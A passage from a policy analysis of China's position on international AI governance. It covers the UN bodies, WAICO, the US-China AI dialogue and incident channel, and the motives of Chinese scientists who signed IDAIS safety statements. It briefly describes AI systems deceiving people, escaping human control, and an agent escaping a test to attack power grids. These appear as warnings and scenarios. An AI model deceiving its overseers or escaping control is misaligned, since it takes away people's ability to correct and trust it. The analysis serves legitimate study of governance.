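In every text since 2024, Chinese officials have called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance or given it a "central role". They support two new UN bodies, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), describes how both started work.

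The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was the first international AI forum to bring all 193 member states together with companies, researchers and civil society. It will meet again in New York in May 2027, but the General Assembly has not yet authorised any sessions after that. The Panel has 40 members, and one of its two chairs is the IDAIS convenor Yoshua Bengio. The chairs decided not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the Panel's evidence.

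One body provides a forum and the other provides evidence, but neither supervises anyone. So when Beijing says the UN should lead, it is supporting a process that cannot currently carry out the Venice plan. The UN could create a stronger body later, as the Foreign Ministry suggested in 2023, but a body that worked by consensus would need US agreement. Tanner and colleagues report that Washington took part in Geneva only at working level and that its representative emphasised adoption and economic growth.

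China's interest in development is also fairly typical of governments. In the consultations before the Geneva session, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. This makes it harder to dismiss Beijing's emphasis on helping poorer countries as a way to avoid discussing safety, although it could partly be that.

Some of the more practical work on testing happens below the policy level. At an ITU summit in Geneva that same week, CAICT, where two of the Shanghai signatories work, invited organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models. Shared tests would help the scientists' plans, because an international body can't compare countries' results if each country runs different tests.

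### What is WAICO?

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed an intergovernmental body called the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at WAIC on 26 July 2025. Xi Jinping promoted it to other leaders that November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that, at a State Council Information Office press conference in June 2026 on a white paper about global governance, officials said preparations were speeding up and invited all parties to join.

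Twenty-nine countries signed the World AI Cooperation Organization's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Foreign Minister Wang Yi signing for China. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founding members. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. According to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July. That brought the total to at least 34.

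The United States was not among the first 29. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) describes them as coming from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe.

WAICO is an independent organisation headquartered in Shanghai. It is not a UN agency, although its members commit themselves to the purposes of the UN Charter. This is odd, given that Beijing wanted to discuss an institution within the UN framework. The 2026 hosts addressed the problem only loosely, writing that WAICO would be open to all countries, stay in touch with other international organisations and explore "appropriate forms of cooperation" with them.

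The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization's tasks are mostly about development. The hosts want it to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and countries that don't, by helping the Global South to innovate, use AI and govern it. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by a Moscow-based association of communications authorities, lists similar objectives, including wider international cooperation, better access to AI services and the promotion of safe AI. People's Daily's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi called the organisation an answer to "the call of the Global South".

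Safety is among its aims, since Xinhua also reports that members want AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair". But neither Xinhua's summary of the agreement nor the chair's statement mentions inspection, audits, dangerous capabilities or any power over members, and neither describes the body's organs or voting rules. The agreement itself may cover some of this, but a right to inspect members' laboratories would have been such an achievement that Chinese officials would probably have mentioned it at the signing.

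Even if WAICO got such powers and its members adopted the Venice minimum of registration, disclosure and tripwires, the rules would cover China and a few developers elsewhere, but none of the leading American companies. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. The rules would still be worthwhile, because China has the second-largest share, but they would leave out most of the models that worried the London signatories.

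American suspicion makes US membership of WAICO unlikely. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* in August 2026 that some people in Washington saw WAICO as China's response to Pax Silica. Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that want to secure their supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Kazakhstan has signed up to both, joining Pax Silica in June and signing the WAICO agreement three weeks later.

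Chinese scholars who study the subject don't seem to expect a regulator either. In *全球人工智能治理趋势* (2026), a report for WAIC, Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan University describe WAICO as a key platform for cooperation with the Global South. They think a uniform global framework with high standards is unlikely soon, and suggest starting with reciprocal limits on cyberattacks, disinformation and the misuse of models. But they also want countries to agree on red lines for intolerable risks, including highly autonomous systems that escape control. The report isn't official policy, but it shows that people in China can support red lines without expecting WAICO to enforce them.

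### How the scientists' functions compare with Beijing's

For each function, the table uses the strongest version in the five statements. "No official position found" means the four policy texts and the public accounts of WAICO don't settle the question.

| Function | What the scientists want | What Beijing supports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convening | A body that brings national safety authorities together | UN discussions on AI; WAICO | Tracks, in general terms |
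| Standards | Minimum safety measures that every state adopts | Widely agreed standards that leave room for national differences | Exceeds |
| Capacity building | Governments able to evaluate models; benefits of AI shared widely | Training, infrastructure and access to AI, especially for the Global South | Tracks; Beijing gives it more weight |
| Threat information | Arrangements for sharing it among leading AI jurisdictions | Information sharing, emergency response and an incident channel with the United States | Tracks |
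| Mutual recognition of tests | Countries recognise one another's safety frameworks | Mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment | Tracks, in general terms |
| Audit | International audit of countries' regulations | "Auditable" AI and shared certification practices; nothing on auditing governments | No official position found |
| Verification | Research now, and possibly checks between states later | Nothing specific to checks between states | No official position found |
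| Conditional market access | Access depends on the audit, or its loss is a later penalty | Lower barriers and fair competition for companies from all countries | Diverges, on present wording |
| Enforcement | Multilateral institutions with enforcement mechanisms | Accountability rules for the use of AI; no penalties for states | No official position found |

Beijing's support is strongest for the functions that are easiest for governments to accept. A government can attend a meeting or send a warning without changing its laws, but an audit could embarrass it and a market ban could cost its companies a great deal of money. Other large countries would probably show much the same pattern, so the table is weaker evidence about China in particular than it might seem.

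Beijing could move closer to the scientists on standards with fairly little effort. Chinese officials already want a "widely recognized safety governance framework", and TC260 has proposed studying common norms on catastrophic risks. The remaining disagreement is over whether a country could opt out. The Venice signatories wanted the international body to ensure that states adopted the minimum standards, while officials repeatedly stress national conditions.

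### Could Beijing accept an audit as the price of market access?

The Beijing signatories would close foreign markets to companies from any country whose AI regulations failed the international audit.

Parts of this plan are closer to the official position than they seem. The Foreign Ministry has said since 2023 that companies selling AI abroad must obey the receiving country's laws. If Indonesia required every imported model to pass a cyber test, a Chinese exporter would have to take it, and Beijing could hardly object on grounds of sovereignty. Similarly, a foreign company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public would have to go through China's filing system.

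The Foreign Ministry also objects mainly to barriers that are unilateral or discriminatory. A rule negotiated by many governments and applied equally to American and Chinese companies would be neither. Chinese officials use the phrase "equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules" for this. In 2026 the WAIC hosts wanted governments to consider international trade rules for AI, which could include a safety requirement.

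The body the scientists describe would be difficult for Beijing to support because it would audit governments rather than products. A Chinese model could pass Indonesia's test and still lose its Indonesian customers because auditors had found fault with China's regulator. Beijing would have to let outsiders decide whether its laws were good enough, after insisting for three years that countries should respect one another's policies and differences.

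Poorer countries would also have reason to object. A government with no AI regulator would presumably fail the audit, and a start-up there could lose its foreign customers even if its product was harmless. The WAIC hosts asked for "fair participation in global competition by enterprises from all countries" and lower thresholds for cooperation. Beijing would find it hard to promise that to WAICO's members and then support a rule that shut some of them out. A long transition period and help setting up regulators would reduce the problem, but the Beijing statement includes neither.

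Beijing would also worry about how Washington might use the audit. In his WAIC speech in July 2026, Xi opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). To a Chinese official, an audit that American experts helped to design could look like a new kind of export control. The scientists would answer that the audit applies to the United States as well, but that is a good answer only if the United States agrees to take part.

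Beijing would find it much easier to accept tests of products than audits of governments. Each importing country would set a safety test, and countries would recognise one another's results. But these tests would miss any dangerous model that a company used only at home. They would also leave a gap that the Fudan scholars describe, in which companies train and run their models wherever the rules are loosest and countries compete to relax them. The scientists wanted to audit whole countries largely to stop anyone from building dangerous systems in such places. Product tests would give up most of that benefit, so I think the scientists and Beijing differ in substance, not just in wording.

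### Would China let other states check its claims?

The scientists' proposals on verification are more modest than those on market access. The Venice signatories asked for research first and mentioned checks between states only as a possible later step.

The closest official language is in the 2023 Initiative, where the Foreign Ministry says AI technology should be auditable, open to supervision, traceable and trustworthy. The ministry doesn't say who would do the auditing. The sentence follows a passage about developers making their systems easier to explain and predict, so it most likely refers to checks on companies by their own regulators. In the same document, the ministry supports developing technology for AI governance, which could include verification tools, but neither passage clearly commits Beijing to foreign inspection.

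The 2025 proposal on mutual recognition could lead towards verification almost by accident. For example, a laboratory in Shanghai might test a Chinese model and find that it can't carry out serious cyberattacks, and Indonesia might agree to accept the result.

1. The two countries have to use the same test, or at least tests that they consider equivalent.
2. Indonesia has to believe that the laboratory is competent and independent of the developer.
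3. It also has to know that the model on sale in Jakarta is the one the laboratory tested, and not a more capable version.

Paperwork and visits can mostly handle the first two steps. The third requires verification methods like those the Venice signatories wanted to fund. Indonesia might trust the company when the product is a customer-service chatbot, but it probably shouldn't when the model is close to a red line. If Chinese officials seriously applied their own proposal to the most capable models, they would need methods similar to those the scientists want.

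Secrecy would be a problem for any verification method that needed direct access to a model. The export controls that Beijing proposed in October 2026 cover the weights and training methods of very large models, so foreign inspectors would probably need a licence to take either out of China. Methods that confirm a single fact, such as the amount of computing power used in training, would be easier to accept. Washington would have similar objections to Chinese inspectors at American laboratories.

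China and the United States have meanwhile made promises that neither can check. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an interview in which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents agreed in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent also said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). He mentioned no way to confirm that either army was complying. An outsider would find it very hard to tell whether an officer had thought about a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

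In this agreement, China again accepted a principle without a procedure for verifying compliance. The agreement neither supports nor undermines the scientists' case for verification. Governments often begin with promises they can't check, and the Venice signatories thought better methods would let governments promise more.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments revived their official talks on AI in 2026, after a two-year gap. At a summit in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", in particular to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. China's Commerce Ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the first discussion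 took place in September, during the eighth round of trade talks.

Xi then visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and the two sides announced a regular dialogue and a separate channel for reporting AI incidents. Their accounts agree on the main points. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), is only a few sentences long. According to it, the two countries will discuss the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next round in November and set up a communication channel for incidents.

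The White House calls the talks the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Chinese officials have kept the older term. The wording probably reflects Trump's taste more than a difference over substance, but it could confuse people who take "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability.

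The two sides also differ over the dialogue's role in global governance. Guo Jiakun of the Chinese Foreign Ministry called it an "important pathway" for global AI governance and in the same answer asked for a central role for the UN, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. American officials present it as a way for two competitors to manage shared dangers. On 19 November, Trump said at the APEC meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). If both governments keep to these positions, the dialogue won't grow into an international body, even if Beijing wants it to.

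American officials have supplied most of the agenda. Bessent has suggested discussing autonomous agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. On 10 November, he said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xiao wrote before the September talks that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda and had therefore left Washington to shape the discussion. Guo's later remarks were no more specific.

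**The incident channel** is the most concrete result, but much of it is undecided. Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026) describes earlier talks about a system for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. After the summit, InfoCom found that the White House had not said when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would have to share. By 17 November, it was still unclear who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

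These details would matter in a crisis. If an AI agent escaped from a test at a Chinese company and began attacking American power stations, Washington would have little time to work out whether the attack was deliberate, which is the danger Xiao describes. A quick message from Beijing could prevent retaliation, but only if the company had told the Chinese government, and the right American official received the message and believed it. China's rules don't yet guarantee that the government would be told, because companies don't have to file models that they use only internally.

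It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue, but as of 21 November there was no confirmation that officials had held a separate working session. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* described the summit as friendly but without a major breakthrough.

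On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Xiao had warned in August against imposing new restrictions just before a dialogue. Disputes over chips or tariffs could end the AI safety talks too. The talks are especially exposed because they began within the trade negotiations, and the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

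### Is this the coordination the London group asked for?

Beijing supports the general direction of the scientists' proposal. The London signatories wrote in April 2026 that the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate, and within five months the two governments had agreed to talk regularly. Both governments also share the signatories' main concern, that criminals and terrorists will use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. There is no evidence that the statement caused any of this, and both governments had other reasons to act, including the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model that spring.

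The dialogue covers some subjects that the London group mostly left out. Bessent's interest in uncontrollable agents is closer to the 2025 Shanghai statement, and the agreement on military decisions goes beyond anything in the London text.

The governments have promised less on the subjects the London group raised. The group wanted a legal compact on testing and delayed release, but officials have so far talked only about exchanging best practices for testing, which wouldn't require either side to change anything. The signatories also asked for arrangements to share information about threats. The incident channel may provide part of this, but if it is only for national security emergencies, it won't carry routine warnings, such as that a criminal gang has started using a particular model against hospitals. The group also called for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, which neither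 side has announced as a topic.

Xiao suggests that each government begin by naming emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, and that technical experts from both countries meet regularly. These steps would settle some of the open questions about the channel, and neither requires a new organisation or a change to either country's laws. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

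## Why did Yao, Zhang, Xue and the others sign?

They probably signed mainly because they think the danger is real. The evidence is strongest for Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi, who have all warned people in China that AI could threaten human survival. Xue Lan and Fu Ying have said less, mostly to foreigners, so it is harder to tell how much they fear AI and how much they want China to help write the rules for it.

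None of the five seems to have explained publicly why they signed an IDAIS statement. The closest thing to an explanation is a May 2023 newspaper interview in which Zeng said why he had signed a different appeal. Any broader answer is an inference from what else they said and signed, and from what they stood to gain.

### What would each explanation lead us to expect?

There are four plausible explanations, and somebody could easily sign for all of them at once.

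If the signatories believe AI could cause a catastrophe, we would expect them to say so at home as well as abroad, and in Chinese as well as English. We would also expect them to have started before the government took much interest, and to keep going when the subject is unpopular. They could still disagree about when a catastrophe might happen or what to do about it.

Scientists could also sign out of professional interest, because AI safety is a young field and anyone who helps to found it can hope for funding, students and influence. Scientists with this motive would ask for more money for safety research, set up institutes and compete to lead them.

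Scientists who mainly wanted to maintain contact with the West would care more about the meetings than the text. They would accept general wording, avoid subjects the two governments quarrel over, and keep attending as relations got worse.

If the signatures mainly served Beijing's desire for a voice in global rules, the demands should stay close to official positions. The signatories would call for a central role for the United Nations, criticize American export controls and propose little that restrained Chinese companies. They should also express more alarm in London than in Beijing.

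Remarks to Chinese audiences are therefore the most useful evidence, because they do little to impress foreigners, whereas a warning given only in English could serve any of the four purposes. The evidence is still imperfect, since a scientist can also use a domestic warning to ask officials for money.

### What have they said in China?

**Yao** has given some of the starkest warnings. At the WAIC conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than humans and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). He thought the destruction could come from the nature of the machines or from malicious people.

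In June 2025 Yao warned about deception: "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." MIRI quotes this sentence from a South China Morning Post report. MIRI collects statements that support its case for international action, so some context may be missing, but the warning fits the rest of Yao's record. He had signed the Beijing red line on deception 15 months earlier, and deception became a main theme of the Shanghai statement a month after his warning.

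Yao gave a more technical reason in July 2025, when he told Yicai Global that artificial general intelligence was arriving faster than expected and, unlike traditional algorithms, came with no theoretical guarantees. A mathematician can often prove that a conventional algorithm will always give the right answer, or work out how often it will fail, but nobody can do this for a large language model. Yao won his Turing Award for work on the theory of computation, so one would expect him to reach this objection on his own.

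He is not hostile to the technology. At the 2024 conference he also said that AI had made data security 100 times harder to manage but could raise world output from $100 trillion to $1,000 trillion if it made everyone ten times as efficient (Sun 2024, *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder*).

**Zhang Ya-Qin** provides the best evidence in Chinese. In a 2024 text on the website of his institute, Tsinghua AIR, he describes three kinds of risk. AI can produce convincing fakes, such as imitations of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. As it spreads into physical and biological systems, it could do great harm if it escaped control or fell into the wrong hands. It could also threaten human existence, a risk he compares in scale to nuclear weapons and pandemics. He rejects the view, which he attributes to people in the technology world, that the government should regulate AI only after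 engineers have finished building it, because he thinks that may be too late.

Zhang then repeats two Oxford demands, compulsory registration and immediate shutdown, almost word for word for his Chinese readers. He even keeps the demand to register open-source copies, which conflicts with Chinese policy. If Zhang had signed in Oxford only to please foreigners or to help the government's image, he would have had little reason to repeat that demand at home.

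He softened the package. He left out the independent audits and the monitoring of large data centres, although he does want somebody to evaluate the most advanced models. He asks companies, state funding bodies and research institutes to put 10 per cent of their investment into research on AI risk, rather than the third that the Oxford group wanted for safety research. Perhaps he thought a third was unrealistic in China, or perhaps he signed the joint text without ever much liking the figure.

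**Zeng** has given the only direct explanation of a signature. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing models more powerful than GPT-4. When Shen Qiusha (2023) asked him why a pause was necessary, in *对话曾毅*, an interview for the Shanghai newspaper Wen Hui Bao, Zeng answered that generative AI could turn a potential risk into an actual one within weeks. He said companies were all building large models, but few said how they would prevent the risks. In his view, people had started experimenting too aggressively and before they were ready. He doubted that six months would be long enough, but thought it much better than making no preparations.

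Zeng told Shen that existing AI was a tool that only looked intelligent and had no real understanding. He worried about false information, and about people handing decisions to a machine that can't bear responsibility for them. This explanation has little to do with superintelligence.

Two months later, Zeng went much further at the UN Security Council, saying that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and the long term. He repeated the warning three years later at the World Peace Forum in Beijing, on 4 July 2026, and said people must never forget their responsibility to control AI. The forum has an international audience, but the warning also reached Chinese readers through the news site Guancha, which put it in a headline, *AI取代人类,并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026).

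There is less evidence about **Xue**, and most of it is documents he helped to produce. He chaired an advisory body to the science ministry that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, which said AI should always stay under human control. He was also the lead drafter of a paper, published by several Chinese institutions in July 2024, that described AI safety as a global public good. The Oxford signatories had used that phrase nine months before the paper, and it became the title of the Venice statement two months after it. So Xue may have helped to carry the idea from the dialogues into Chinese policy research and back, though the phrase is common in economics.

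In April 2026, on a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders, Xue said that regional and bilateral efforts on AI were "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". He was criticizing institutions more than warning of disaster. On the same panel, Zeng said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk.

**Fu** led work in 2019 on a set of AI principles, which included the idea that AI should be safe and controllable. Her fullest recent statement is an English-language article in the South China Morning Post in February 2025. In it, she raised concerns about current AI and possible future systems, and urged the leading AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. It is unclear whether Fu or Xue has given Chinese audiences a warning as strong as Zhang's.

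### Where do they disagree?

| Signatory | How near is the danger? | What arrangement do they favour? |
|---|---|---|
| Yao | General AI is arriving faster than expected (2025) | Global safety governance, with Shanghai as a leading centre |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | General AI may be ten or even twenty years away, but regulation must start now (2024) | Registration and strict rules for the most advanced models; governments cooperate on shutdown |
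| Zeng | Extinction is a risk in the short and long term (2023) | A global framework centred on the UN |
| Xue | No date given | International agreements that are less fragmented |
| Fu | Concerned about current AI and future systems; no date given | Cooperation among the leading AI powers |

Zhang's timeline is the longest, but he still predicts that robots will outnumber people within ten years, and that humans and machines may merge into a new form of life within fifty or a hundred years. These expectations give him good reason to worry about losing control, but also reason to want development to continue. He would leave ordinary models largely unregulated.

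Fu differs from Zhang on open-source models. In her article she disputed Yoshua Bengio's warning that publishing powerful models could lead to catastrophe. She accepted that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency helps people find problems. Fu didn't sign the Oxford statement, which demanded that open-source copies be registered. This could equally mean that she signs only what she agrees with or that she signs only what suits a government that promotes open-source AI.

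Zeng's preference for the UN appears in a report he led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge for the World Internet Conference, which has Chinese state backing. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues propose a UN-centred framework and use the phrase "community with a shared future for humankind", a favourite of Chinese diplomats. They also criticise countries that use export controls and "technological blockades" to gain a strategic advantage. Dozens of people contributed, including Hu Naying of CAICT and staff of Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, so the official tone may not be Zeng's own choice.

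The Oxford and Venice joint statements, by contrast, mention neither the United Nations nor export controls. Zeng signed both, so he was willing to endorse plans that left out the UN, Beijing's favourite institution. But his Western colleagues might well have refused to sign a text that criticised American policy, so the omission of export controls is not purely a Chinese choice.

Given these disagreements, the scientists probably weren't all working from one official script. The government could still have set limits and let them argue within those limits.

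### What else did they sign?

Zeng also signed the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published in May 2023. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Singer and colleagues report that other Chinese academics and industry leaders signed too, but name only Zeng.

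Both of Zeng's 2023 signatures came before the first dialogue and before the Foreign Ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative, so he wasn't simply following either. The signatures are weaker evidence that he would accept limits on Chinese companies. In March 2023, a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4 would mainly have held back OpenAI and its American rivals and given Chinese developers time to catch up, and the one-sentence statement sets no requirement that anyone could violate.

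*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue co-wrote for the journal Science in May 2024, is stronger evidence than a signature on an open letter, because co-writing a paper means taking some responsibility for its argument. Fu and Zeng did not co-write it. The paper warns of large-scale misuse and of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Xue has said little about loss of control in his own name, so the paper is probably the best evidence that he takes it seriously.

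Two of them also worked on the first International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led and the British government published in January 2025. Zeng sat on its expert advisory panel and Zhang was a senior adviser. That took more effort than signing a page of recommendations, though the report was meant to assess the evidence rather than recommend policy.

Two appeals from 2025 would be better tests. The Global Call for AI Red Lines calls on governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A Chinese scientist who signed the second would be going well beyond official policy, which puts innovation first. The works cited here don't show whether Yao, Zhang, Xue, Fu or Zeng signed either appeal,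 so neither can be used as evidence about them.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, two months after its chief executive signed the Beijing statement. The commitments require developers to set risk thresholds that would trigger safety measures. Zhipu may have been worried about its models, but a company that wants foreign customers also benefits from being listed alongside its best-known competitors.

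### Who would gain from a larger safety field?

Many of the signatories would benefit if AI safety received more money and attention. The Oxford and Venice groups both wanted far more funding for safety research, and much of it would presumably go to university laboratories like theirs. Zhang urges the best and brightest to go into governance research, and reports that his institute has made significant progress in it. Yao praised Shanghai as a centre of safety governance within days of a dialogue that his institute there co-hosted.

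The commercial interest is clearest for RealAI, whose chief executive, Tian Tian, signed twice. Shen described RealAI in 2023 as one of the few companies in the world that sell protection against AI. It detects AI-generated content and looks for weaknesses in other developers' safety systems, so compulsory testing would bring it customers. Tian may still be sincere, since people often start safety companies because they are worried about safety.

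Chinese institutions also competed for position, roughly as professional ambition would lead us to expect. Singer and colleagues write that after Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in late 2023, several Chinese groups seemed to be bidding to become the national equivalent. Zeng announced a Chinese AI Safety Network in June 2024 and later led a similar institute for the city of Beijing.

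But ambition explains the timing of these projects better than it explains the signatories' fears. Singer and colleagues trace concern about catastrophic AI risk among Chinese technical experts to the late 2010s, when there was little money or prestige in it. Yao in particular had little left to gain. He was 78 in 2025, held the highest award in his field, and had received a public letter from Xi Jinping praising his scientific work. Zhang also asked Chinese readers for 10 per cent after signing a demand for a third, which is odd if he mainly wanted research funding.

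### Did they want to keep in touch with the West?

In the text that Tsinghua AIR published, the Venice signatories call on states to treat AI safety as an area of academic and technical cooperation, separate from the contest over AI capabilities. After the earlier Oxford meeting, Yao stressed the need to "work together as a global community", according to CHAI. Fu wrote in 2025 that geopolitical tensions were casting a shadow over scientific collaboration, and that few people could see much promise in it.

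Such contact has become harder to keep up. The United States has restricted American exports to BAAI, the partner for the 2024 Beijing dialogue, by putting it on the Entity List, and American legislators have proposed limits on AI research with China. Meetings about safety are among the easier contacts for both sides to defend, which probably helps explain why the series has survived.

The comparison with the Pugwash conferences, which Gardels traces to a 1955 appeal by Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell, shows how the organisers would like people to see the dialogues, but it isn't evidence of what a particular Chinese participant wanted.

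Contact alone doesn't explain the text. Scientists who only wanted to meet could have signed a paragraph in favour of cooperation, which no official would have minded, without proposing penalties for states or an international audit of their own government's regulations. Fu, Xue and Zeng also signed even though they joined the Venice discussions remotely and missed most of the informal contact.

### Were they useful to Beijing?

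Several of the signatories also lead CnAISDA, a network that Singer and colleagues, who conducted dozens of interviews, call "a passport to important conversations". They infer that the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions, while the experts backed it out of genuine concern about catastrophic risks. Their paper is about CnAISDA, not the dialogues, but many of the same people are involved in both.

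Even if signing was useful to the state, the scientists did not necessarily sign because the state wanted them to. If they had been speaking for Beijing, their warnings would probably have sounded more like Beijing's. Thorbecke reports in *AI armageddon looks different from China* that in September 2026, after a week of warnings from Silicon Valley that AI could destroy humanity, China rejected what it saw as "fearmongering". Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI's dangers on 13 September without mentioning extinction. His main concern was that deepfakes and influence operations could damage social stability, and cyber threats came second. Yao and Zeng, by contrast, had told audiences in China that AI could wipe people out.

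Talk of extinction isn't popular in the Chinese technology industry either. The Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika, summarising a New York Times report in *Китай не боится «конца света» в сфере ИИ* (2026), describes a widespread view there that American companies use such warnings to slow their Asian competitors. Jie Cai, a researcher at Tsinghua, said people in the industry often ignore the subject and focus on capabilities and innovation. Another person quoted in the report asked how anyone could convince the Party that something in a computer was a threat, when the authorities can cut off a whole city's electricity.

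Some of this suspicion appears close to the signatories. An essay published by Tsinghua CISS, the centre Fu has led, argues that defining AI risk has become a new arena for international competition, and links the American emphasis on "existential risks" from "frontier models" to that competition. A Chinese scientist who uses the same vocabulary may therefore seem to some colleagues to have accepted an American way of describing the problem. The signatories have been willing to accept this small drawback.

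The case that these views were useful to Beijing is strongest for Fu. In her 2025 article, she introduced a Chinese institution to foreign readers, appealed for cooperation and defended open-source models, an area where Chinese companies are strong. A diplomat assigned to improve China's position in AI governance might have written much the same thing, but someone who honestly held those views would have too, and Fu's interest in controllable AI goes back at least to 2019.

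### How much does a signature cost?

Sceptics can fairly say that the scientists sacrifice very little by signing. The terms in the Beijing red lines are so loose that a signatory can support them without accusing any company or ministry. Most of the demands are addressed to governments in general. The signatories also appear alongside some of the most famous scientists in the world, at meetings where Chinese officials have been friendly.

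The scientists' ties to the state make the problem worse. Yao, Zhang and Xue work at a public university, and Singer and colleagues note that Chinese university presidents are generally Party officials and that research priorities have to fit national aims. A scientist in that position may sign only what officials will tolerate. If so, the statements show much more about what officials tolerate than about what the scientists would say without those limits.

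The obvious reply is that several demands go beyond official policy, including the registration of training runs and the audit of countries' regulations. Zhang's Chinese text strengthens this reply, because in it he made the case for registration to the people it would affect. The warnings from 2023 and early 2024 also count for more than recent ones, since Xi himself spoke about loss of control in 2026 and the subject has become much safer to discuss.

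This reply doesn't fully answer the sceptics. Officials can accept a demand that goes beyond policy, and may even like respected scientists to float ideas that the government doesn't have to defend. The proposed audit also doesn't threaten anyone's job, because no country is about to create it.

Neither side can prove its case from the public record. Sceptics have no known example of officials making a Chinese signatory remove a sentence, or of a scientist staying away because of pressure, because most drafts are private and people who decline to sign rarely say why. Nor can those who trust the signatories name a demand that the scientists signed despite official opposition. The organisers also presumably invite people who already worry about AI, so even if every signatory was sincere, the signatures would be weak evidence of what Chinese scientists in general think.

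Criticism of a specific Chinese company or regulation would reveal more about the signatories' motives than a sixth statement would. If Yao or Zhang said publicly that a particular Chinese company should not have released a model, or that the filing system misses dangerous models, that would be hard to explain as diplomacy or a bid for research money.

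## How much weight do the signatories carry inside China?

The best-known signatories can get senior officials to listen to them, and a few of them advise the government. They have probably helped make loss of control over AI a respectable subject in Chinese policy. There is much less evidence that they have changed what the law requires of Chinese AI companies. Their clearest success is CnAISDA, the network of Chinese institutions that several of them helped build and that mainly represents China abroad.

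### Whom can they reach?

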